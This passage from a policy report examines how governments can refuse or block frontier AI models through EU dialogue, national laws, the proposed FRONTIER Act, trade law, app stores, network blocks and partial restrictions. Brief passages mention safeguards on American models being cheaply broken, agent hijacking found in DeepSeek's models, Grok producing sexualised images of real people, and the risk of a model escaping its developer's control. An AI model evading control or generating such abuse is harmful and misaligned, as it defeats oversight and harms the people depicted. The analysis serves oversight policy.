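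The Commission argues that dialogue improves companies' practices without a legal fight. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are carrying it out, and the AI Office reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. Virkkunen said some companies got no request in August because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company's engineers may explain a problem more openly in a working meeting than its lawyers would in a reply that could lead to a fine. Dialogue also has a political advantage, since President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under another law.

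Starting with dialogue was reasonable for hosted models from companies that want European customers. The case for dialogue is less convincing for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the Commission found the voluntary documents inadequate and then had to ask a further round of questions. Dialogue also achieves little when a developer doesn't answer. Evaluating one model already on sale would be a modest next step. It would restrict nobody's access and give the Commission its first independent check on a provider's report.

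### Outside evaluators

The AI Office is also trying to make providers' own evidence more reliable by setting standards for the outside evaluators they hire, who are separate from the experts the Commission can appoint under Article 92. In July 2026 the office presented 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring these evaluators on their knowledge of the subject, such as biology or hacking, and their independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes this as the office's current view, which may change, so it isn't yet a binding standard.

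On 27 November the office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This could partly make up for the lack of power to test models before release, because an embedded evaluator might study a model months before it goes on the market.

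Most of the terms are still open. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see models a provider uses only internally, its training data and its incident records, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks who should grade the evaluators, and on what grounds and for how long a provider might delay publication. If a provider could delay a critical finding until after the launch, the AI Office might learn of the danger no earlier than it does now.

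## Legal grounds for refusing a model outside the European Union

Few countries outside the EU have a law that lets an authority refuse a model because of what someone determined to misuse it could do. Governments have mostly acted on other grounds, such as privacy, obscene images or distrust of the model's country of origin. The table sorts these grounds by type. The last one listed is still only a proposal.

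| Ground | What has to be shown | Who decides | Speed | Does it reach determined misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing before launch (China) | The provider must show that its service passes a security assessment | The internet regulator | Often months, but the service can't launch meanwhile | Barely, since the tests are mostly about content |
| AI statute (South Korea) | The provider broke a duty | The science ministry | An investigation comes first | Partly, through a duty to assess and reduce risks |
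| Control of foreign technology (US) | A link to a hostile state and a serious security risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Almost three years in the first case | Only indirectly |
| Ban on government devices | A risk to the government's own systems | The government, as a user | Days or weeks | No |
| Privacy law | Unlawful use of personal data | The data-protection authority | Days | No |
| Content law | Illegal or harmful output | A communications ministry or regulator | Days or weeks | Only if the harm is already visible |
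| Emergency order (US proposal) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Immediate once served | Yes, for the gravest harms |

### Filing and assessment in China

China comes closest to requiring permission to deploy a model. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens a service that could sway public opinion, which in practice includes public chatbots. The provider has the burden of proving that its model is acceptable. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the regulator can have other agencies block it.

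The accompanying technical standard sets numerical pass marks. A provider must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. Other governments could also pair their rules with a numerical standard.

Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and the rights of individuals. Under an earlier version of the requirements, providers were supposed to watch for models that could help make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons, but there was no test for this. A model could therefore pass easily and still be very useful to a skilled attacker.

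The Measures also exempt research and internal company use, so a Chinese firm can run foreign open weights for its own staff without filing anything. Leading American developers don't offer their models in mainland China. There is therefore little evidence of how regulators would treat a frontier model that a foreign company wanted to sell there.

### Duties for foreign providers in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets a size threshold, such as an average of a million Korean users a day.

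The Act's safety duties are the part relevant to misuse, and they cover advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it.

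The order has to address a breach. If a developer assessed the risks carefully, took sensible measures and reported everything, but the model remained dangerous, the ministry would have trouble finding a violation. The fine for defying an order is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a large American developer, damage to its reputation and its Korean business would matter far more than the fine.

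### American controls on technology from hostile states

Since 2019, an executive order and the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit dealings in information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries", which include China and Russia. Under the rules, which cover AI, the Secretary must find that such a country owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier, and that the dealings pose either an undue risk to American networks or infrastructure or an unacceptable risk to national security.

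The Commerce Department first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky. That was almost three years after the Justice Department asked for a review. A company gets an initial decision and 30 days to respond before the final one, so even a quick case takes months.

The power depends on who controls the supplier. A model that helps a criminal write malware is equally dangerous whether it comes from China or a friendly country, but the power covers only the Chinese one. The Secretary could try to include misuse under "national security", which is a broad term, but the rules are better suited to hidden access, espionage and sabotage. The agent hijacking that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models would therefore be a more natural ground for refusal than Kimi's hacking ability.

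The rules may also be difficult to apply to open weights, because the emergency-powers statute behind them bars the president from restricting imports of "informational materials". In 2020, federal courts relied partly on this exception when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning the video app TikTok. A distributor could argue that a model's open weights are informational material too, since they are a file of numbers that anyone may copy, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

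In July 2026, the government appeared ready to go further. Cooper (2026), writing for Engadget, relayed a CNBC report that officials wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese models, which many American firms had adopted to save money. The officials' reported wishes did not bind any company. The testing framework that the White House finished in August excluded open-weight models, the form in which most American companies get the leading Chinese models. A firm deciding whether to build on Kimi would still have had reason to worry, because the supply-chain rules would let the Secretary act later.

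A third country that copied these rules could exclude Chinese models, but it could not exclude American ones unless it listed the United States as an adversary.

### Bans on government devices

A government needs much less justification to keep a model off its own computers than to ban it for the public. Australia ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products from official systems and devices on 4 February 2025, about two weeks after the company released R1. Taiwan and several American states took similar steps within weeks. These governments were protecting their own data and networks, and they could act on suspicion.

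Banning a model from government devices does not stop criminals from misusing it on other devices. The ban's indirect effects may be larger if contractors must also follow it or if private companies treat it as a warning.

### Suspensions under privacy and content law

The authorities behind the best-known refusals were not assessing whether models had dangerous capabilities. For example, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Italy is an EU member, but many countries outside the EU have similar laws.

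| Case | Legal ground | What the authority wanted | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | GDPR: no clear legal basis for training on personal data, too little information for users, no age check | A proper notice, ways to object and correct data, and an age gate | About four weeks, to 28 April | OpenAI made changes and returned; the Garante fined it €15 million in 2024, which OpenAI contested |
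| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | GDPR: the company's answers about its use of data were inadequate | An end to processing Italian users' data | From 30 January, with no end date announced | DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it, and no quick settlement followed |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Privacy law: transfers of data abroad without proper consent | Changes to its privacy policy and deletion of transferred prompts | About ten weeks, from 15 February to 28 April; new downloads only | DeepSeek cooperated, and the app returned to the stores |
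| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Rules against prohibited online content, after users made sexual images of real people | Measures to prevent such images | About three weeks, from 10 January to 1 February | The government restored access on conditions |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Communications law, on the same complaint | Effective safeguards | 12 days, from 11 to 23 January | Access returned after the company added safeguards |

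These cases show that an authority can act within days. The Garante acted against ChatGPT ten days after a fault exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, and against DeepSeek two days after sending its first questions. Both authorities could see the problem from outside, without a cyber range or a biology trial, by reading a privacy policy or noticing that a child could open an account.

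In four of the five cases, the company then made changes and returned. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, the companies behind Grok, and found that their replies relied too much on users to report bad images. Blocking Grok got a better response from them. This suggests that a short suspension can be an effective bargaining tool against a company that wants access to the market. It is weaker against a company that denies being subject to the law, as DeepSeek did in Italy, because the authority may be left with an open-ended ban.

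Of the five cases, Grok's is the closest to determined misuse, because the authorities objected to what people were doing with the model and asked for safeguards. But the harm was already happening in public, and officials could point to particular images. An authority that wanted to refuse a model because it might help someone make a pathogen would have to defend a forecast, probably with test results it could not publish. None of the five cases shows that a court would accept such a forecast.

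The privacy orders against DeepSeek also barely address open weights. They concerned the company's own service, and DeepSeek had published R1's weights before either privacy authority acted. Someone who runs R1 on a private computer sends DeepSeek no personal data, so the privacy complaint largely no longer applies, but the model can still be misused.

It would be a mistake for a government to use a privacy order as cover for a security decision if the company can fix the privacy fault. OpenAI was able to write a better privacy notice in four weeks, and the Garante then had no reason to keep ChatGPT out, however capable the model was.

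### The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a power to restrict dangerous models. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

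That means a present or impending risk of a single incident as severe as those in California's SB 53, with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
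- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

For misuse, the first kind matters most. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a ransomware attack provides human oversight, so the Secretary would have to argue that the model helped make a cyber weapon. As under SB 53, ordinary fraud would rarely qualify.

The words "not publicly available" in the bill's definition of weapons help could also lead to disputes. A developer could argue that any help a downloadable model already gives is publicly available, and a court might have to decide whether the drafters meant to allow this. The bill separately excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't rely on that exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot, but the definition of weapons help has no such qualification.

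#### How an order would work

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary view of the risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect when the developer received it and would last at most 45 days.

The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 more days with a new finding each time.

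Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. A single court in Washington would then hear the case and could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The penalty for a violation would be up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

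An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. By default, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The order could reach a cloud reseller working with the developer, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded the weights earlier and was acting alone. The remedy is therefore much weaker for open-weight models, even though the bill makes no exception for them.

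The power also covers foreign developers whose business touches American commerce. But it applies only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese model trained with fewer would fall outside it, no matter how well it performed on a cyber range.

#### What it would mean for other countries

The Secretary could limit an order to "particular persons or categories of persons". That might again mean foreigners, as in the Fable 5 directive. Under the bill, however, the Secretary would have to describe the risk, state what would end the restriction and lift it once the risk had passed. Final orders would be public, with redactions, but the bill doesn't require publication of provisional ones. A foreign government could therefore see a service disappear for six weeks without an official explanation.

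The bill would make these orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that gave another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival state, could still argue that it was free to use export controls.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide before a release whether to block the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would have to hire licensed private verifiers, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. But the verifier could not stop the release and would be paid by the developer. Sexton wants a mandatory review with a yes or no answer, and a CAISI budget of at least $100 million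 instead of $15 million. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, similarly finds that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

Sexton is right about the gap, although filling it would give the White House even more influence over releases, a danger the memo acknowledges. An emergency power suits a model that turns out to be much worse than expected, but not the more common situation where the tests are inconclusive and nobody can call the danger imminent.

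#### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. That same month, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said the bill would not advance, according to Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

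The two lead sponsors have since released a revised outline that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, require outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue, and allow corrective orders when a serious risk goes unaddressed. As Faisal describes it, a corrective order sounds less drastic than a suspension but might be available earlier, since a serious risk need not be imminent.

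Neither version had reached a floor vote by late November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the likely new committee chair favours stronger oversight, but Trump would still have to sign any new bill or Congress override his veto. The same is true of a separate House proposal from July, which would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

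### No blocking power in Britain

Britain has one of the most skilled testing institutes but no specific power to refuse a model. Its government promised in July 2024 to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. If it found a model intolerably dangerous, ministers would have to persuade the developer not to release it or look for another law they could use to block it.

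The United Kingdom's closest legal ground for refusing a model is the Online Safety Act 2023, under which the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers or app stores cut off a service. The Act must cover the service, and the service must have broken the Act's rules on illegal content and harm to children. This could apply to a chatbot that produces illegal images, but probably not to a hosted model that can attack a company network and has produced nothing illegal in public.

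### What trade law allows

A refusal that domestic law allows can still breach a trade agreement. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has separate rules for goods and services, both written before downloadable AI models existed. A hosted model fits the rules on services, because the provider supplies it across a border from its own servers. A robot or a laptop with a model inside is a good. The rules that apply to downloaded weights are less clear, and WTO members have never agreed how to classify digital products of this kind.

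Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization (WTO) member must treat similar services from all other members equally, unless it has listed an exemption. Two further duties, to keep a market open and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones, apply only in sectors where the member has made commitments, as many have for computer services. In a 2005 dispute over online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body treated a complete ban as a quota of zero. A country with full commitments may therefore breach them just by refusing a hosted model.

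A receiving country can defend its refusal as necessary to protect public order or human life and health, or to enforce its laws on fraud or privacy. To judge necessity, WTO panels weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. They also ask whether the country could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. A complaining government would surely suggest better filters or identity checks, so the receiving country should ask for these first and keep a record of how the model performs when retested with them.

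The country must also avoid arbitrary discrimination. The United States lost part of the gambling case on this point because it kept out foreign betting sites while one of its laws appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A country that refused a foreign model but left an equally dangerous domestic one on sale would have the same problem.

#### Security exceptions

WTO members can also take measures they consider necessary for their "essential security interests", but mainly in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country alone can judge whether its measures qualify. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that panels may check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure could plausibly relate to it. In 2022, other panels rejected American security defences, including one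 for steel tariffs.

The fear that criminals will misuse a commercial product does not easily qualify as an international emergency. A country would have a much stronger case if it had evidence that a hostile state was using the model to attack its networks. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) and the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that Britain has joined, do not require an emergency. They let a party take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security.

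#### Clauses on source code

Article 19.16 of the USMCA forbids a party to demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for letting in software owned by a person from another party. Regulators can still require a company to hand over the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it from disclosure. A Canadian regulator could use this exception to examine one suspicious American model, but a standing rule that every developer must submit its code before launch would be harder to defend.

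Article 14.17 of the CPTPP has a similar ban but no such exception for investigations. It is narrower, though, covering only mass-market software and excluding software for critical infrastructure. A government can still require changes to code to make it comply with the law, and can invoke the agreement's general exceptions. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the CPTPP, so the clause does not directly protect software that American or Chinese companies own.

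These source code clauses have limited effect on model testing, because a tester can send prompts to a model, even with its safeguards off, without seeing its source code. Whether the clauses cover model weights is unsettled. A government could argue that they don't, because weights are learned numbers rather than instructions that a programmer wrote. A developer would reply that the weights are the most valuable part of its software and deserve at least as much protection. A cautious regulator would therefore ask to test the model on the developer's own machines.

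### A country that tests only Chinese models

A WTO member that requires tests before launch only for hosted models from China breaches its duty of equal treatment unless it has a relevant exemption. If a rule distinguishes services only by origin, a panel can presume that they are otherwise alike.

The country would then have to explain why American models need no test. Hacking ability is a poor explanation, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on the British cyber ranges. Weak safeguards are a better explanation, since Kimi refused none of the tasks. But FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards of two American models, so American safeguards can be weak too. The country could also point to published weights, but some American developers publish theirs.

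The remaining ground is the security exception, which might succeed for a country in a serious conflict with China, particularly if it feared hidden access or sabotage. A country that traded normally with China and cited only the risk of criminals would have a weak case. The source-code clauses would not help China, which belongs to neither agreement. If Mexico singled out American models, the United States could also challenge it under USMCA, but testing them through an ordinary interface would not trigger the source-code clause.

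The country could avoid most of these problems by basing the rule on how dangerous a model is. It could require tests for any model above a capability threshold, and stricter tests where the weights are public or the safeguards fail. Such a rule might still affect mainly Chinese developers, and China could call it disguised discrimination. But the country would at least have test results to show for each model, and it would also catch a dangerous model from a friendly state.

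WTO disputes take years, and the remedy is usually to change the measure in future. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses can stall the ruling by appealing, unless both sides have joined an alternative arbitration arrangement. A small country probably has more to fear from direct retaliation, such as tariffs or the loss of other technology, than from a WTO case.

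## How a model is blocked in practice

An authority with the legal power to refuse a model still has to get someone to cut off access. The table compares six points where this can happen.

| Blocking point | Who must act | How quickly | Whom it stops | What else it disrupts | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and location checks | The provider | Hours, if it is willing | Most customers in the country, or one misuser it has identified | Products that call the model | Yes, within hours |
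| App stores | The store or the app's developer | Days, if they agree | New phone users | The rest of the app, if the model is one feature among many | Yes, within days |
| Network blocking | Internet providers, on a government's order | Days | Casual users | Other services that share the blocked address | Yes, within days |
| Cloud hosting | Each cloud company that runs the model | Days to weeks | People who can't run the model themselves | Customers' products on that cloud | Yes, but customers may have moved |
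| Weight repositories | The site that stores the files | Hours to days | People who have no copy and won't look elsewhere | Research, and models built from the original | The files can return, but earlier copies never went away |
| Businesses that build on the model | Each business, or a government as its customer | Weeks to months | The business's staff and customers | Services that need a replacement model | Yes, at the cost of rebuilding |

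The times in the last three rows are rough estimates rather than figures from actual cases.

### Providers and app stores

The provider can act most precisely, because it can close a single account, disable one function or cut off a whole country. But it has to identify the users the block applies to. Anthropic could not do this in June, when an order about foreign nationals led it to shut down two models for everyone.

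Location is easier to check than nationality, but location checks also let many people through. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries, and early users needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using it. They trained a classifier on abstracts before and after ChatGPT polished them, then ran it on preprints (papers posted before peer review). By August 2023, it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was 7.7% higher in restricted countries than elsewhere.

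Greater demand may explain the higher use in restricted countries. China accounted for over 80% of the preprints from these countries, and its scientists may have needed more help with English. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use in the restricted ones. They can't show how much higher use would have been without restrictions, but the restrictions did not bring it close to zero. OpenAI tightened its checks in July 2024, after the period they studied, so a provider that enforces its restrictions more strictly may now block more use.

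Removing an app can be quick if the developer cooperates. One day after Italy's data-protection authority sent its first questions, DeepSeek replied that it had withdrawn its app from Italian stores. But the website still worked, as did the service for people who had already registered (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). People in South Korea who had already downloaded the app could also keep using it after it left the stores there (Fortune, 2025). Some Chinese phones, including Huawei's, appear to come with DeepSeek installed, so Apple and Google can't keep it off those phones.

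App stores may also refuse to remove an app. In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores. Seven weeks later the commissioner sent Apple and Google notices describing DeepSeek as illegal content, but neither company removed the app. In November 2026, however, Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, from its store worldwide. The removal followed reports that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). A regulator that can only request removal will probably have more success with a complaint about harm to children than with a disputed point of privacy law.

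A store can also restrict an app without removing it. In South Korea, the X app's age rating on Google Play rose to 19+ in June 2026 after Grok's policy on adult content changed (Tsai, 2026, *X app age rating raised to 19+*).

### Whom a network block stops

A determined misuser will usually make the effort to get around a network block or find another model, while a casual user is more likely to give up. Companies are also easier to stop, because they need contracts, technical support and a lawful way to pay. Many employers forbid circumvention tools on work devices.

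In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). About a week later, people in both countries could still reach it, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026). The blocks were therefore incomplete, but we can't tell from this how many people they stopped.

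Blocking a model in a country can reduce total use much more than it reduces misuse. Suppose a model has a million ordinary users and 1,000 determined misusers in a country, and a block stops 70% of the ordinary users but only 10% of the misusers. Total use falls by about 70%, but 900 misusers remain. If each of them makes as many attempts as before, with the same success, the harm from misuse falls by only 10%.

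### What Italy's suspension of ChatGPT changed

Italy's four-week suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 is an unusually good test of a block's effects because it began suddenly and neighbouring countries had no such restriction. OpenAI carried out the suspension by closing the service to people in Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users' activity on four working days before the suspension with four after it. To separate the suspension's effect from other changes, they compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain over the same days.

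Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect of the block on how much code Italian users produced, though users resolved slightly fewer reported software problems. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the evidence for the improvement in quality was more robust than the evidence for the increase in quantity. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, but they can't rule out that it had simply distracted them.

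Interest in circumvention tools rose sharply after ChatGPT's suspension in Italy began. On the first working day, searches for one kind of tool were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale of relative interest. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. Use of another tool rose by about 9%. This pattern is consistent with people finding a way back to ChatGPT after a brief search, although Kreitmeir and Raschky could not observe whether the searchers regained access.

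*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used data on about 8,000 professional users and reported that output fell by around 50% for two working days before recovering. The study's 2024 version replaces that result. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity in Italy immediately fell by 8.7%. It also found that searches for circumvention tools rose during the suspension and returned to normal afterwards.

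These estimates measure the effect of the suspension. If many people got around it, losing ChatGPT altogether could have a larger effect. Programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant, and the models of 2023 were much less useful than today's. A government should therefore not use the 2024 result as evidence that blocking a current model would not harm its software industry.

None of these studies measured criminal use. The search data do suggest that a few days may be enough for motivated people to adapt.

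### What the DeepSeek restrictions achieved

Christakis and Raj find that DeepSeek's use stayed low in North America and Europe in the year after it released R1, and they partly credit regulators. Their evidence can't separate the effect of the restrictions from other causes, and they acknowledge that Western users had plenty of alternatives. Many of the restrictions covered only government devices, so ordinary people could keep using the service.

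DeepSeek's use was much higher where American services were restricted or hard to get. Microsoft estimated its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. In Africa, the free chatbot also appealed to people who could not afford the alternatives, and its share reached 18% in Ethiopia.

A restriction can change a company's behaviour even if it does not block all access. After South Korea's suspension, DeepSeek let users there opt out of having their prompts used for training, introduced age checks and stopped sending prompts to another company in Beijing. Christakis and Raj attribute these changes partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, which includes ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. By contrast, Italy's ban was still in force a year later.

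### Open weights before and after release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a country can ask it to delay, remove dangerous knowledge from the model or offer the model only as a hosted service. Even a delay of a few weeks could help if the developer gives network defenders hosted access in the meantime, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers get their own copies. But the country has to ask early, since the hosted launch may come only days before the weights are released, as it did with Kimi K3.

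A country without a valuable market or government contracts to offer will probably have to act with larger countries or persuade the exporting government to intervene.

Blocking the developer's app after a model's weights are released does not block copies of the weights. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, while regulators were restricting the company's chatbot. This figure counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how fast downloads would have grown without the restrictions, but the restrictions did not stop the weights from spreading.

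A government can still act against hosting, commercial use and procurement:

- **Hosting.** It can order domestic cloud companies not to offer the model. This matters most for models too large for ordinary computers, such as Kimi K3. A foreign cloud company may still serve them, and a domestic one may not know what a customer runs on a rented machine.
- **Commercial use.** It can forbid companies to sell products built on the model, or require them to add filters and account monitoring. Established companies will mostly obey because they have something to lose.
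- **Procurement.** It can refuse to buy such products for its own use, which needs no cooperation from the developer.

The United States used the third option in October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the order also covers apps built on DeepSeek's models. The Chinese government objected that Washington was stretching the idea of national security. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that agencies will have trouble tracing DeepSeek inside other companies' products, and that the order does not affect private computers or personal use.

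Tracing will get harder as developers build on each other's models. By September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese base models, according to Stanford research that Christakis and Raj cite. If a repository removes only the original model, the adapted versions stay available, but removing those too may take down thousands of harmless projects.

### Partial restriction or a full block

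A provider can also keep a model available but disable its most dangerous function, or limit that function to people it trusts. The restrictions on Grok's image editing show that this approach is promising but difficult. From 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, many of them sexualised pictures of real women. On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, which cut the number of images significantly, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

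*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes how X then blocked users worldwide from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. These restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, so users could continue there in private.

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations on X from February and March in which Grok had produced an image, to see what still got through. An AI model flagged likely abuse and a person checked each flagged case. In about 3% of the conversations, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. The researchers could not verify consent, but nearly all the requests were about someone other than the user.

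This 3% can't show how well the restrictions worked, because Fontana and colleagues have no comparable figure from before the restrictions began. The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of the images posted in the January surge were sexualised pictures of women, but it used a different definition. The later study does show that abuse continued throughout the five weeks it covered.

A provider should probably look first at its most active users. Only 839 users made the confirmed requests, and a fifth of them accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20%, so closing their accounts might have prevented a fifth of the abuse if they had not come back. Building a better filter would be harder, because many users asked for a series of small edits, such as a new outfit or a different pose, that can look harmless when a filter checks them one at a time.

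Disabling a function does more harm when the danger is hacking, because defenders and attackers need much of the same help. A model that refuses to write exploits also can't help a hospital check whether an attacker could break into its systems. It is better to keep the function available to vetted defenders. The receiving country should give the provider its own list of these defenders, such as hospitals, power companies and the national cybersecurity agency. Otherwise the provider and the exporting government will decide who counts as trusted, and foreign defenders may have to wait for access, as they did with Mythos 5.

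In the invented example, suppose the provider limits the dangerous function to 5,000 vetted users, but 2% of the 1,000 misusers still gain access. Then 20 misusers can use it, compared with 900 under the network block. The other 995,000 ordinary users lose that function but keep the rest of the model.

That result depends almost entirely on the 2%. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues calculated an exposure target of about 1.5% of public access. It would fall to about 0.74% if the limit on added harm were $500 million a year instead of $1 billion. They want auditors to test identity checks and to look at how often criminals take over trusted accounts and whether approved customers pass access on to others.

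A full block denies the model to the country's own defenders, doctors and software companies, but not to attackers abroad. It is easiest to justify when the provider won't cooperate, can't separate the dangerous function from the rest, or can't keep people who would misuse the model out of a group of trusted users. Even then, the authority should tell the provider what it must change before the model can return. South Korea's privacy regulator published its list of corrections for DeepSeek on 24 April 2025, and the company's app was back in the app stores four days later.

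## Relying on another country's evaluation

A government needs test results before it can refuse a model or tell the provider what to fix, and few governments can produce their own. Even the best-known testing bodies are small for the work they face.

### What the testing bodies can afford

CAISI operates on about $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that it would need at least $84 million to carry out its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan. Sexton takes his higher figure of $100 million from another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, and from an early draft of a House bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. All these figures come from people who want CAISI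 to grow, but even the lowest, $67 million, is more than four times the current budget.

The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but few people to use them. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even more limited. He cited a recommendation from the civil society group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

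Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The latest British Budget added £500 million for a group of purposes that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools and hospitals, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which doesn't give the institute's share. Canada, a more typical receiving country, is spending C$50 million to expand its own institute, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. (ISED is the Canadian industry ministry.)

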